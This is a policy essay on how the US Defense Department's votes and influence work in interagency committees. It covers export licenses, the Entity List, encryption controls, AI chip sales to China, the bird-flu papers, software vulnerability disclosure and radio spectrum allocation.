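When an American agency finds a software flaw, a committee decides whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw for spying, and the Defense Department has one of the votes. Two other American committees have handled similar questions about dual-use technology. Defense also votes on the one that rules on export licenses. It had a seat but no vote on the one that advised whether scientists should publish two studies of a dangerous flu virus.

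### How the government decides an export license

Congress has delegated its constitutional power over foreign commerce to the executive branch (Congressional Research Service, 2018). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues export licenses for dual-use goods. President Clinton set the procedure for disputed cases in December 1995 with *Executive Order 12981* (Federal Register, 1995). Commerce had previously chosen most of the applications that other departments saw. The order let the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, along with an arms control agency that later merged into State, review any application they wished.

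| Step | Who decides | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce checks the application and sends it to the other departments | Commerce | 9 | 9 |
| Each department recommends approval or denial | Nobody yet | 30 | 39 |
| The Operating Committee discusses a disagreement | Its chair alone | 14 | 53 |
| A department appeals to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority | 5 + 11 | 69 |
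| A department appeals to the Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries, by majority | 5 + 11 | 85 |
| A department appeals to the President | The President | 5 | 90 |

The steps add up to the order's overall 90-day limit, which excludes time Commerce spends waiting for missing information, checks on the buyer or assurances from a foreign government.

The procedure puts most of the work on the department that objects. If a department doesn't respond within thirty days, Commerce treats it as having no objection. A department that wants a license denied must give reasons and cite the law behind them. The chair of the Operating Committee, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, hears the other members and decides without a vote. That decision stands unless a department appeals within five days. Only a Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, can make the appeal.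 Defense therefore gets a vote only in cases that a senior official thinks are worth appealing. Representatives of the Joint Chiefs of Staff attend all three committees without a vote.

Few figures on the results are public because the law keeps license files confidential. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2022 that Commerce had approved 94 percent of the applications it decided for technology exports to China in 2020. Records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in October 2021 show that, over about five months from November 2020, Commerce approved 69 percent of applications to supply the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and more than nine in ten for the chipmaker SMIC. These rates don't show how often Defense objected. They are probably also inflated, since companies with hopeless cases have little reason to apply.

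### The list that is easier to join than to leave

Huawei and SMIC were both on the Entity List by the end of 2020. The list names foreign companies and other organizations that American exporters need a license to supply with specified goods. The Commerce Department started it in 1997, and a rule in the Federal Register (2008) widened the grounds for listing and gave listed firms an explicit right to ask for removal.

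The End-User Review Committee, with members from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a majority can add a firm, but only a unanimous vote can remove one or change its entry. The same text was in force in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*. Any member may propose a change, and the committee must vote within 30 days unless all members agree to wait.

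When adding a firm takes a majority but removing one takes a unanimous vote, the list grows longer than it would if a majority could do both. Suppose four departments consider 32 firms a year, and each is as likely to vote for a listing as against it. At least three vote in favor in five of the 16 possible outcomes, so the committee adds an average of 10 firms a year. Suppose the departments also review every listed firm once a year, and each is as likely to vote for removal as against it. All four vote for removal in one of the 16 outcomes. An initially empty list would reach 76 firms after ten years and 137 after thirty, and level off at 160, when removals match additions. If a majority could also remove firms, the list would level off at 32.

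The firms on the two lists would be equally dangerous on average, and only the voting rule would differ. The effect is clearest when the departments split two against two on a firm, because the committee can then neither add it to the list nor remove it. In practice, departments read the same intelligence and often agree rather than voting at random, which narrows the gap. The real list has grown to well over a thousand entries, and much of that growth followed events such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which would have lengthened it under any voting rule.

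The unanimity rule gives Defense only a limited veto over removals from the list, because a department that loses the vote may appeal to the same two committees that hear license disputes, and those decide by majority. Commerce, State and Energy could therefore remove a firm over Defense's objection, although few officials will pursue an appeal for a foreign company, and Defense could then take the matter to the President.

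Commerce also keeps a list of trusted foreign buyers, called validated end-users, for which the voting rule is reversed. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the committee must be unanimous to grant the status, but a majority can take it away. Both rules make restriction easier, which benefits any member who favors it, whether or not that member is Defense.

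### Encryption leaves the munitions list

Until the end of 1996 the State Department licensed strong encryption as a munition, and in practice it relied on the NSA's judgment of each product. Companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which left 65,536 times fewer possible keys to search than DES. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley graduate student, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 university computers. A 1996 National Academies study of encryption policy had recommended letting companies export DES-strength products freely. Most members of the study committee held clearances, and the committee concluded that the public could debate the policy properly without classified information.

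In November 1996, Clinton moved commercial encryption into the Commerce Department's licensing system, with concessions to the security agencies. His order gave the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, a vote on encryption cases alongside Defense. The order, reprinted in the U.S. Code, also provided for measures to develop "a key recovery management infrastructure", a successor to the Clipper chip's key escrow. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to build a key recovery system.

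The administration then gave up these conditions one by one. In September 1998, two months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine won the DES contest, the White House dropped the key recovery requirement for 56-bit products. In January 2000 Commerce let companies sell retail encryption of any strength to private buyers in most countries after a single technical review. Louis Freeh, the FBI's director, and Barbara McNamara, the NSA's deputy director, had both testified against loosening the controls.

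Their agencies' votes on license applications gave them little protection, because the President changed the rules that the committees applied. His reasons were unrelated to the committees. Foreign companies were selling strong encryption, and a majority of the House had co-sponsored a bill to lift the controls. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in favor of the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, finding that the controls on publishing encryption source code violated his right to free speech. The deputy defense secretary, John Hamre, appeared at the White House that September to support the new policy, so by then the Pentagon's leaders had accepted it. The NSA also kept a benefit, since companies had to send it technical details of the products they submitted for review.

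### AI chips for China

Commerce began to restrict sales of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022. It tightened the rule a year later, after the chip designer Nvidia had produced slightly slower versions for Chinese customers. The stated purpose was military, to keep China from using the chips for weapons and intelligence. License files are confidential, so most of what Defense argued in particular cases is not public. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled its predecessor's plan for worldwide limits on AI chips. It also blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, but reversed that decision within months.

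On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking a 25 percent share. Commerce sent the license applications to State, Energy and Defense, which had the usual 30 days to respond, according to The Standard's *US launches review of advanced Nvidia AI chip sales to China*. In January Commerce replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Among other conditions, the rule required tests by an independent American laboratory. It kept the presumption of denial for the same chips coming from other countries, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026).

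Replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review mattered more than any single vote, although the committees and their voting rules did not change. Supporters of a sale no longer had to make the case for an exception, and a department that objected had to explain what was wrong with the particular buyer.

In early 2026, the State Department held up licenses for Nvidia chip sales. The Commerce Department had finished its analysis, but State wanted more safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *US security process delays Nvidia chip sales*. Members of Congress were also uneasy, and in January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to require export licenses for certain chips, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

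The license records became public because of a provision in the export control law that requires Commerce to give its licensing information to the chairman or senior minority member of the appropriate committee on request. Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren invoked this provision over the H200, according to the Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*. On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican chairman published records, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

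Commerce had approved the export of 879,868 AI chips to China, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals covered six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). They included 150,000 chips for the internet company Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Tencent, Alibaba and two other approved buyers, Baidu and BYD, are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of companies that it says work with the Chinese military. The Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after Commerce had approved their licenses, and the list does not bind Commerce in any case.

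Few of these chips seem to have reached China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). One reason is that Beijing held back its own approvals.

Kessler pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* (November 2026), which cited three people with knowledge of the matter. Two of them told The Information that he sometimes ordered approval over other departments' objections, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (November 2026), which doesn't name the departments. If the account is right, Commerce was using its power under the 1995 order, which lets the Operating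 Committee's chair overrule the other departments until one of them appeals.

The other account, *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), describes Defense's position using six sources who had heard or been briefed on the discussions. It reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, wanted controls on companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, especially one called Megaspeed. Only Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick resisted, warning of a trade war. Trump sided with the majority on November 5, as he had in May and August, but six days later Commerce had still not acted. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the rest.

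Defense therefore had the votes and the President's agreement but still got nothing for months. Any member of the End-User Review Committee can propose a firm for the Entity List and force a vote within 30 days. Caputo and Curi mention no such proposal. A successful proposal would still have gone to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which drafts changes to the list.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, finished studies of H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from person to person. Both teams had made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier sent his paper to the journal *Science*, and Kawaoka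 his to *Nature*.

NIH asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers before publication. The board's voting members were mostly university scientists and physicians. More than a dozen federal agencies, including the Defense Department, had representatives who could speak but not vote. One voting member, David Franz, had commanded the Army's biodefense laboratory but had since retired and served as a private expert.

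The voting members unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. They reasoned that a pandemic could do immense harm, while only a small number of scientists and health officials needed the full methods. They urged the government to create a way of sending the details to those people. The government announced the advice in December 2011. It wasn't binding, but the government endorsed it and both journals held the papers.

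The plan then ran into legal problems. Since 1985, American policy had been to leave federally funded basic research unrestricted unless an agency classified it, so there was no established category between public and classified. Export rules exempt research that scientists mean to publish openly, but a withheld section would lose that exemption, so an author might need a license to send it to a foreign laboratory. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export license before he submitted his revised paper.

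A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, made up largely of flu specialists, favored eventual publication in full. On March 29 and 30 the American board met again to consider revised versions and heard a classified briefing from intelligence officials. It voted 18 to 0 for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's.

The majority said the revised papers made clearer that the viruses were less deadly to ferrets than many readers had assumed, and they no longer thought the details would immediately enable misuse. They also said that health officials watching for dangerous changes in wild viruses could use the findings, that the government had just issued a new policy for overseeing such research, and that restricted distribution had turned out to be impractical. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board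 who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, wrote to NIH that the meeting's agenda and speakers had been chosen to produce the result. *Nature* published Kawaoka's study in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

This case counts against the idea that secrecy in civilian bodies comes from the military. Civilian scientists first chose secrecy without any votes from defense agencies. They then reversed themselves after a classified briefing, although in the first section's worked example such a briefing pushes members toward secrecy. Defense representatives attended and may have influenced the discussion, but civilians cast the votes and gave the published reasons. Osterholm's complaint suggests that the office that sets a meeting's agenda can matter more than either group, and in this case a civilian health agency set it.

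### Flaws in software

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. An intelligence agency that finds one can use it to break into an adversary's computers, but everyone else who runs the software remains exposed until the maker learns of the flaw and fixes it. The U.S. government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw secret. "Equities" are the interests that agencies have at stake.

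The government wrote its first rules on software flaws in 2010 and kept them classified, but agencies didn't follow them for about three years. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that only the NSA reviewed the flaws it knew about, and that it did so internally (*U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*). Officials revealed the process in 2014, while denying that the NSA had known about a serious flaw called Heartbleed.

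The danger of keeping software flaws secret became hard to ignore in 2017, when hackers published an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The agency had reportedly used the tool for more than five years. Microsoft had issued a repair in March, apparently after a warning from the NSA, but many users had not installed it by May. That month the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. In November the White House published a new charter for deciding which flaws the government should disclose.

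Under the 2017 charter, a flaw goes through these steps:

1. An agency that finds a flaw that is new and not publicly known submits it to the process's secretariat, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other members within one business day. They have five business days to say whether they have an interest and whether they agree.
3. Members who disagree discuss the case, and if they can't settle it, it goes to the Equities Review Board, which looks for consensus and otherwise votes.
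4. A member that disputes the result can appeal through the National Security Council's system of committees, up to the President.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the agency normally tells the software's maker within seven business days. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

The board has members from ten departments and agencies. The Defense Department's seat covers the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. The CIA, the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also have reasons to keep flaws secret. These three and Defense would need two more votes for a majority. The other six members, Commerce, the Treasury, Energy, State, Homeland Security and the White House budget office, have less reason to keep flaws secret.

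The NSA has more influence than its one-tenth of the votes would give it. It runs the secretariat, which receives and circulates every submission and keeps the records. It probably also submits the most flaws. Under the charter, if another agency finds a weakness in encryption that the NSA has certified, the NSA takes over the flaw and submits it. Agencies can exclude from the board's review any flaws they bought under a confidentiality agreement or received from a foreign partner on similar terms, though Zero Day notes that under the 2010 rules they still had to tell the other members how many they had excluded.

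The charter favors disclosure, putting the public's interest first unless there is an overriding need to use the flaw. Officials have long said that they disclose more than 90 percent of the flaws they review. The only detailed figures come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. In fiscal year 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws, 29 of them new submissions and 10 that it had previously decided to keep. The government doesn't know how many of the 39 the makers repaired, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

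These numbers can't confirm the 90 percent claim because they leave out the flaws that the government kept. If it disclosed 90 percent of new submissions, it reviewed about 32 and kept three. If it disclosed half, it kept 29, and the published figures would be the same. The ten reversals hint that it keeps more than three a year, because at about that rate it would need more than three years to accumulate the ten it gave up in 2023. But a single year may be unusual, and an old flaw may lose its value for many reasons. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zero Day that the public also can't tell how often the hacking agencies outvote the others, or how many decisions come from appeals.

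Congress has not written the process itself into law. Andi Wilson, a policy analyst at the think tank New America, warned when the charter appeared that a later administration could change it "with the stroke of a pen", according to FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017). The law that requires the yearly report defines the process by the 2017 charter "or any successor document", according to the text on Congress.wiki. A President could therefore change the preference from disclosure to secrecy and still comply with that law.

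Jason Healey, a cybersecurity scholar, and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that a surge of flaws found with AI will require changes to the process. A board built to debate flaws one by one can't do that for thousands. But Ofonagoro (2026) points out in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* that companies using AI to find and repair their own flaws could shrink the stock that governments rely on. The government's new AI cybersecurity clearinghouse is meant to coordinate repairs, and the NSA can't keep any flaw that reaches a maker this way. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the clearinghouse's promises were overblown.

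### What the vote was worth

A rough measure of Defense's voting power is how often its vote would decide the outcome if every member voted by coin toss. That would happen three times in eight on a four-member export committee that needs three votes, and about one time in four on the ten-member flaw board, which needs six. Defense had no vote on the biosecurity board.

Defense's results have not closely matched the strength of its vote. Its vote is strongest in export control, yet Defense lost on encryption in 2000, and in 2026 Commerce stalled the chip controls that Hegseth supported. The vote works best where the rules already favor restriction, as with removals from the Entity List. Defense's vote on software flaws is weaker, but the NSA usually already has the flaw in dispute and can keep it without action by anyone else. Licensed chips, by contrast, leave the country unless someone stops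 them. The NSA also runs the secretariat for software flaws, and Commerce does the equivalent job for exports. In both cases, the agency doing this administrative work has had more success than its share of the votes would suggest.

Evidence that a vote changed a particular decision is hard to find for either committee, because neither publishes its tallies. Commerce withholds them because license files contain companies' trade secrets, and the flaw board does so because it can't identify a flaw it means to use. Both could still publish how often Defense was outvoted. The biosecurity board, where no defense agency could vote, announced its counts.

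## Defense and the radio spectrum, 1922 to 2026

Two transmitters that use the same radio frequency in the same place at the same time can interfere with each other. Governments therefore decide who may use which frequencies, where, and at what power. They divide the radio spectrum into bands, measured in megahertz (MHz) and gigahertz (GHz, or 1,000 MHz). Low frequencies travel far, while high ones carry more data over short distances. The bands from roughly 1 to 8 GHz do both fairly well, so phone companies and radar designers want them.

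Separate frequencies don't fully prevent interference, because a receiver's filter never blocks neighboring frequencies perfectly and a strong signal nearby can overwhelm a weak one. Many spectrum disputes are about whether a newcomer must transmit at lower power or an existing user must buy a better receiver.

The United States divides spectrum management between two agencies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), an independent regulator, handles it for companies and for state and local governments. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, handles it for federal agencies, with advice from the Interdepartment Radio Advisory Committee. The War and Navy Departments were among the eight offices at the committee's first meeting, on June 1, 1922, as a speaker recalled at the *Interdepartment Radio Advisory Committee 50th Anniversary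 Dinner* (1972).

The Army, Navy and Air Force now hold three of the committee's 19 seats. Defense officials on this committee judge proposals that affect their own equipment, whereas those on the export committees judge other people's goods. The Defense Department has more frequency assignments than any other federal agency, according to GAO's *Spectrum Management* (2026).

The committee's routine work goes smoothly. An agency that wants a frequency submits the location, power and purpose, and the other members check for conflicts. If a request might cause interference, it does not proceed until the two sides find a solution, which gives each member something close to a veto. The rule protects weather forecasters as much as the Navy. NTIA made 92,000 frequency assignments in 2024, and civilian officials and companies told GAO that they work successfully with the Pentagon.

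Opening a whole band to phone companies is harder. IRAC members are supposed to act in the interest of the whole country, according to NTIA's *Interdepartment Radio Advisory Committee (IRAC)* (2026). A critic who had sat in on many meetings wrote that many members treat NTIA as their law firm rather than as a regulator (Marcus Spectrum Solutions, *An Open Letter to David Redl Upon His Confirmation as NTIA Administrator*). In 2013 the members unanimously elected the Navy's senior spectrum manager as their vice chair (Department of the Navy CIO, *DON Senior Spectrum Manager Elected to IRAC Agency Vice Chair Position*, 2013).

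### Bands that agencies gave up or shared

Since 2004, federal agencies have been able to recover the cost of leaving a band from the money the FCC raises by auctioning it. In 2012 Congress extended this to the cost of sharing a band and let agencies buy state-of-the-art replacements. Each agency estimates its costs, and the FCC sets a minimum price that covers 110 percent of the total. The table's spending figures come from NTIA's *Commercial Spectrum Enhancement Act Annual Progress Report for 2024* (2025) and include civilian agencies.

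| Federal band | Auction ended | Raised | Agencies' spending through fiscal 2024 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1710–1755 MHz (AWS-1) | 2006 and 2008 | $13.7 billion | $1.38 billion | 11 of 12 agencies finished; Energy still spending |
| 1695–1710 and 1755–1780 MHz (AWS-3) | January 2015 | over $41 billion | $3.82 billion | Transition complete; nine agencies still spending |
| 3.55–3.65 GHz | August 2020 | $4.6 billion | $58 million | Shared |
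| 3.45–3.55 GHz | January 2022 | $22.5 billion | $447 million | Transition complete; five defense agencies still spending |

The totals for the two AWS auctions include other frequencies that the FCC sold along with the federal ones.

The AWS-3 auction took about five years from the first federal plan to the last bid. Agencies estimated their costs at $5.1 billion and the time they would need at anywhere from a few months to ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Spectrum* (2025). A dispute unrelated to federal users caused part of the delay. The FCC judged that the satellite company DISH controlled two of the bidders, which lost their small-business discounts and defaulted on 197 licenses, including one for New York that they had won for $1.3 billion. The bidders fought the FCC in court until 2023, by which time its authority to hold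 auctions had expired. Congress later ordered the FCC to start selling the leftover licenses by June 23, 2026.

The Navy kept its ship radars at 3.5 GHz and let others use the band around them. NTIA had first suggested keeping phone companies out of coastal zones that held more than half of the population. The FCC instead created three tiers of users. Navy radars and a few other existing users come first, then companies that bought priority licenses for individual counties, and then anyone with approved equipment. When sensors along the coast detect radar, a database must move other users to a different channel or switch them off within five minutes. This lets others use the band without the Navy having to disclose where its ships are going.

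Sharing spectrum lowers its price. Companies paid about $65 million per megahertz for the 70 MHz of priority licenses at 3.5 GHz, and about $225 million per megahertz in the adjacent 3.45 GHz band. Low power limits and the risk of interruption each explain part of the gap.

The Pentagon helped open the 3.45 GHz band quickly, working out a plan with the White House in 15 weeks in 2020. Bidding began 14 months after the announcement. The agencies estimated their costs at about $13.4 billion, which set the minimum price at $14.8 billion. An estimate of $21 billion would have raised the minimum to $23.1 billion, more than companies bid, and the auction would have failed. An agency's cost estimate can therefore work like a veto, although a panel from the FCC, NTIA and the White House budget office must approve the plans. The Pentagon had spent only 3 percent of the estimate by 2024. The estimate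 may have been padded, or purchasing may just be slow, since the agencies are still replacing equipment.

### Ligado

Ligado Networks held licenses for satellite communications on frequencies near those of the Global Positioning System (GPS), the satellite navigation system that the military operates and civilians also use. The company wanted to use some of its frequencies for a ground-based network. It had tried this before under the name LightSquared, and went bankrupt in 2012 after tests showed interference with GPS receivers.

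The new plan left 23 MHz empty between the network's transmitters and the GPS band and cut each transmitter's power from about 1,500 watts to about 10. But GPS signals travel 20,000 kilometers and arrive extremely weak. A kilometer from a 10-watt transmitter, in open view, the transmitter's signal would still be about 15 million times as strong as the GPS signal. Whether it would disrupt a GPS receiver depends on how well that receiver's filter blocks it.

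The two sides also disagreed about what counts as harm. The Pentagon and the Transportation Department wanted to prevent any signal that would lower a GPS receiver's signal-to-noise ratio by one decibel, which is equivalent to 26 percent more noise. The FCC replied that extra noise is not harmful unless the receiver performs noticeably worse.

In April 2020 the FCC's five commissioners unanimously approved Ligado's plan. NTIA had forwarded objections from the Pentagon and several civilian agencies, while the Attorney General and the Secretary of State publicly backed the company. The FCC had to consider the objections but did not have to follow them.

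The Pentagon's allies in Congress then used the annual defense bill for fiscal 2021 to bar the Pentagon from contracting with any company running such a network unless the defense secretary certified that the network would not harm military GPS. The act also restricted spending on refitting military receivers and paid for a review by the National Academies.

The review, published in September 2022, found that most ordinary GPS receivers would work normally, but that some high-precision models, mostly older ones, could suffer interference. Terminals for the Iridium satellite phone network, which the military also uses, could lose service up to 732 meters from a Ligado device. The reviewers also doubted that the FCC's remedy, in which Ligado would repair or replace affected government equipment, was practical for the military. Ligado dropped a planned trial in Virginia that month.

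In October 2023 Ligado sued the government for about $39 billion, alleging that the Pentagon had taken its spectrum for undisclosed systems. A judge let the main claims proceed in November 2024. The company filed for bankruptcy in January 2025 with $8.6 billion in debt and agreed to let AST SpaceMobile use its frequencies for satellite service to phones.

The military's advisory role did not stop the FCC, but the defense bill gave the Pentagon another chance to oppose the decision. The act probably deterred partners and lenders, though a company with so much debt might have failed anyway. The Academies' findings suggest that the Pentagon's objection had some technical merit.

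### Claims that outsiders can't check

To judge an interference claim, an official needs to know the transmitter's power and location, the receiver's weaknesses, and how much disruption the mission can tolerate. For a radar that tracks missiles, the last two are often classified, because an enemy could use them to jam the radar. An NTIA official with a clearance can read the Pentagon's figures, but has few independent measurements to compare them with. A company deciding whether to bid for the spectrum usually can't see them.

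Unclassified records also lack detail. Agencies request frequencies through software that records the percentage of time a frequency is in use but not the days and hours, and the location of each antenna but not the area its signal covers. The Pentagon is building a replacement that will collect more detail. Even GAO, which usually has wide access to agency records, wrote in 2026 that because of classified data, it could publish only "a partial picture" of the Pentagon's spectrum use.

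The Pentagon runs more than 120 kinds of radar between 3.1 and 3.45 GHz, on land, ships and aircraft, and phone companies want the same band for 5G mobile networks. Congress told the Pentagon to study sharing the band. For the 2023 study, the Pentagon assembled a working group of more than 200 people from government, industry and universities, with a smaller group to handle classified and proprietary information.

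The Pentagon's definition of sharing excluded squeezing radars into fewer frequencies or moving them to other bands. Participants objected and proposed alternatives, but the Pentagon made no changes. Its final report concluded that sharing would not be feasible unless nine conditions were met, including a military right to take back the spectrum in emergencies and equal protection for future federal systems. Some participants told GAO that they did not help write the conditions and never saw the final draft. Pentagon officials answered that participants had been able to comment and that the conditions reflected operational risks.

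GAO found that the study generally followed seven of GAO's eight recommended practices for collaboration. The exception was written guidance on how the Pentagon would use participants' input. But the fair procedure did little for participants, because the Pentagon, the band's largest user, defined the question and wrote the answer. Nobody outside the Pentagon can say how many of the nine conditions were necessary. The arrangement resembles the sole right to draft in the first section's worked example.

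### Protected bands and the fight over a veto

The budget law that President Trump signed on July 4, 2025, restored the FCC's authority to hold auctions and extended it to 2034. It ordered the government to find at least 800 MHz for commercial use between 1.3 and 10.5 GHz, including 500 MHz from federal users, with a revenue target of $85 billion (Hill, 2025, *FCC authority restored, spectrum pipeline set at 800 megahertz*). The law also excluded two bands, 3.1 to 3.45 GHz and 7.4 to 8.4 GHz. Together they cover 1,350 MHz, more than the 800 MHz minimum.

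In *Setting the record straight on how we protected defense spectrum*, Republican senators Fischer and Rounds (2025) claimed credit for the protection and rejected the idea that the Pentagon was blocking progress. The exclusions ended further studies of sharing in both bands. Congress could treat the exclusions as a reasonable precaution, since the 2023 study had already concluded that sharing was infeasible under existing conditions. But it protected the bands without an independently checkable estimate of what moving the radars would cost or how much capability the country would lose.

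Section 1564 of the Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2026 went further. It would have barred any modification of the two bands unless the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff jointly certified it (Breaking Defense, *White House comes out against Senate FY26 NDAA language on DoD spectrum*, 2025). The White House objected that this would hinder the President's authority. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said NTIA could not even move other federal users into these bands without approval from "the sovereigns at the Joint Chiefs" (Broadband Breakfast, *Senate Passes Defense Bill Without Changes to Spectrum Language*). Fischer defended the section as a response to legitimate security concerns.

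The Senate-passed bill included the section, but the House version had nothing similar, and negotiators dropped it. Cole (2025) reported the omission on December 8 in *Pentagon Spectrum Veto Left Out Of Defense Bill*, and Trump signed the act ten days later. The military kept an older, narrower power. Under the fiscal 2000 defense act, the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the Secretary of Commerce must certify that a replacement band will restore essential military capabilities before the Pentagon gives up a band where it is the primary user.

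On December 19, 2025, Trump gave NTIA a year to finish studying the band from 7.125 to 7.4 GHz. He also told the defense secretary to identify the military missions that certain band studies must protect. NTIA is studying four bands, according to its *Band Repurposing Studies*. The other three are 1675 to 1695 MHz, 2.7 to 2.9 GHz and 4.4 to 4.94 GHz. The four bands total 1,035 MHz, so NTIA needs to free nearly half of that spectrum to reach 500 MHz. The law calls for full-power licensed use, which rules out the low-power approach used at 3.5 GHz.

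By July 31, 2026, NTIA had cleared the last of 15 agencies' plans to study the 4.4 GHz band, and work on all four bands was under way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Clears Remaining 4.4 GigaHertz Study Plans* (2026). NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, said in May that the agency's report on the 7 GHz band was on track for December, in *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth at the 2026 CTIA Summit*. Protecting the Pentagon's two bands has shifted some pressure to civilian users, because weather satellites and air traffic radars use frequencies under study. The Pentagon also uses several of the bands under study, so it may still have to give up some access.

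### When civilian agencies object

Weather forecasters and space scientists have fought the FCC just as hard. Satellites help predict the weather by measuring a faint signal that water vapor gives off near 24 GHz. Physics fixes that frequency, so the satellites can't switch to another. When the FCC opened a nearby band to 5G, studies by the weather agency NOAA and the space agency NASA recommended much tighter limits on stray signals than the FCC's. The FCC auctioned the band in 2019 under its own limits.

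The agencies then had to agree on a position for that year's world radio conference. Shortly before a key meeting, the FCC asked the White House to support its position, and some officials told GAO they were unsure who had made the final decision. The United States backed limits that matched the FCC's rules. The conference adopted stricter ones, about 20 times tighter for base stations, and the limits are due to tighten again in 2027.

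GAO's *Spectrum Management* (2021) traced part of the trouble to the agreement between the FCC and NTIA, which called for consensus but had no procedure for when the two couldn't agree. Neither needed the other's approval to act. They signed a new agreement in August 2022. In 2023 the White House created a council of agency heads with a process for taking disputes to higher officials, and GAO then closed its recommendations on the subject. GAO also accepted the 2023 National Spectrum Strategy as proof that the agencies had shared goals. By 2026, NTIA officials said the strategy was no longer active.

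The dispute over 5G near airports is the closest civilian parallel to Ligado. Aircraft use radio altimeters, which work between 4.2 and 4.4 GHz, to measure their height above the ground, especially when landing in poor visibility. In 2020 the FCC opened 3.7 to 3.98 GHz to 5G, leaving a gap of 220 MHz, and companies bid $81 billion for licenses. A week before bidding began, the Transportation Department and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civilian air safety regulator, sent NTIA a letter asking it to have the FCC postpone the auction, but NTIA never forwarded the letter.

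The FAA then used its own powers in December 2021 to prohibit landings that depended on altimeters wherever 5G signals might make them unreliable. AT&T and Verizon, which had planned to switch on their networks that month, waited until January 19, 2022, and then kept many transmitters near airports off or at low power. Airlines fitted better filters or new altimeters, and most restrictions ended in July 2023.

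Civilian agencies can therefore cause delays too. Any agency that depends on old receivers has reason to fear interference from new users of nearby frequencies, and the FAA held up 5G with no defense official in the lead. But its dispute ended within two years, while Ligado's network never opened. The FAA, airlines and phone companies could exchange data on altimeters and transmitters and test the equipment, which is much harder with classified systems. The phone companies were also far richer than Ligado and had paid too much for their licenses to abandon them.

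The same problem is likely to return soon. The 2025 budget law requires the FCC to auction at least 100 MHz between 3.98 and 4.2 GHz by July 2027, according to Hogan Lovells' *America's New Commercial Spectrum Pipeline (Part 1)*. The altimeters' band begins at 4.2 GHz, the top of that range.

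## From AI safety institute to national security testing, 2018 to mid-2026

Congress has written much of its AI policy into defense bills. The National Defense Authorization Act is one of the few bills Congress must pass every year, so it attracts proposals on many other subjects. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal 2026.

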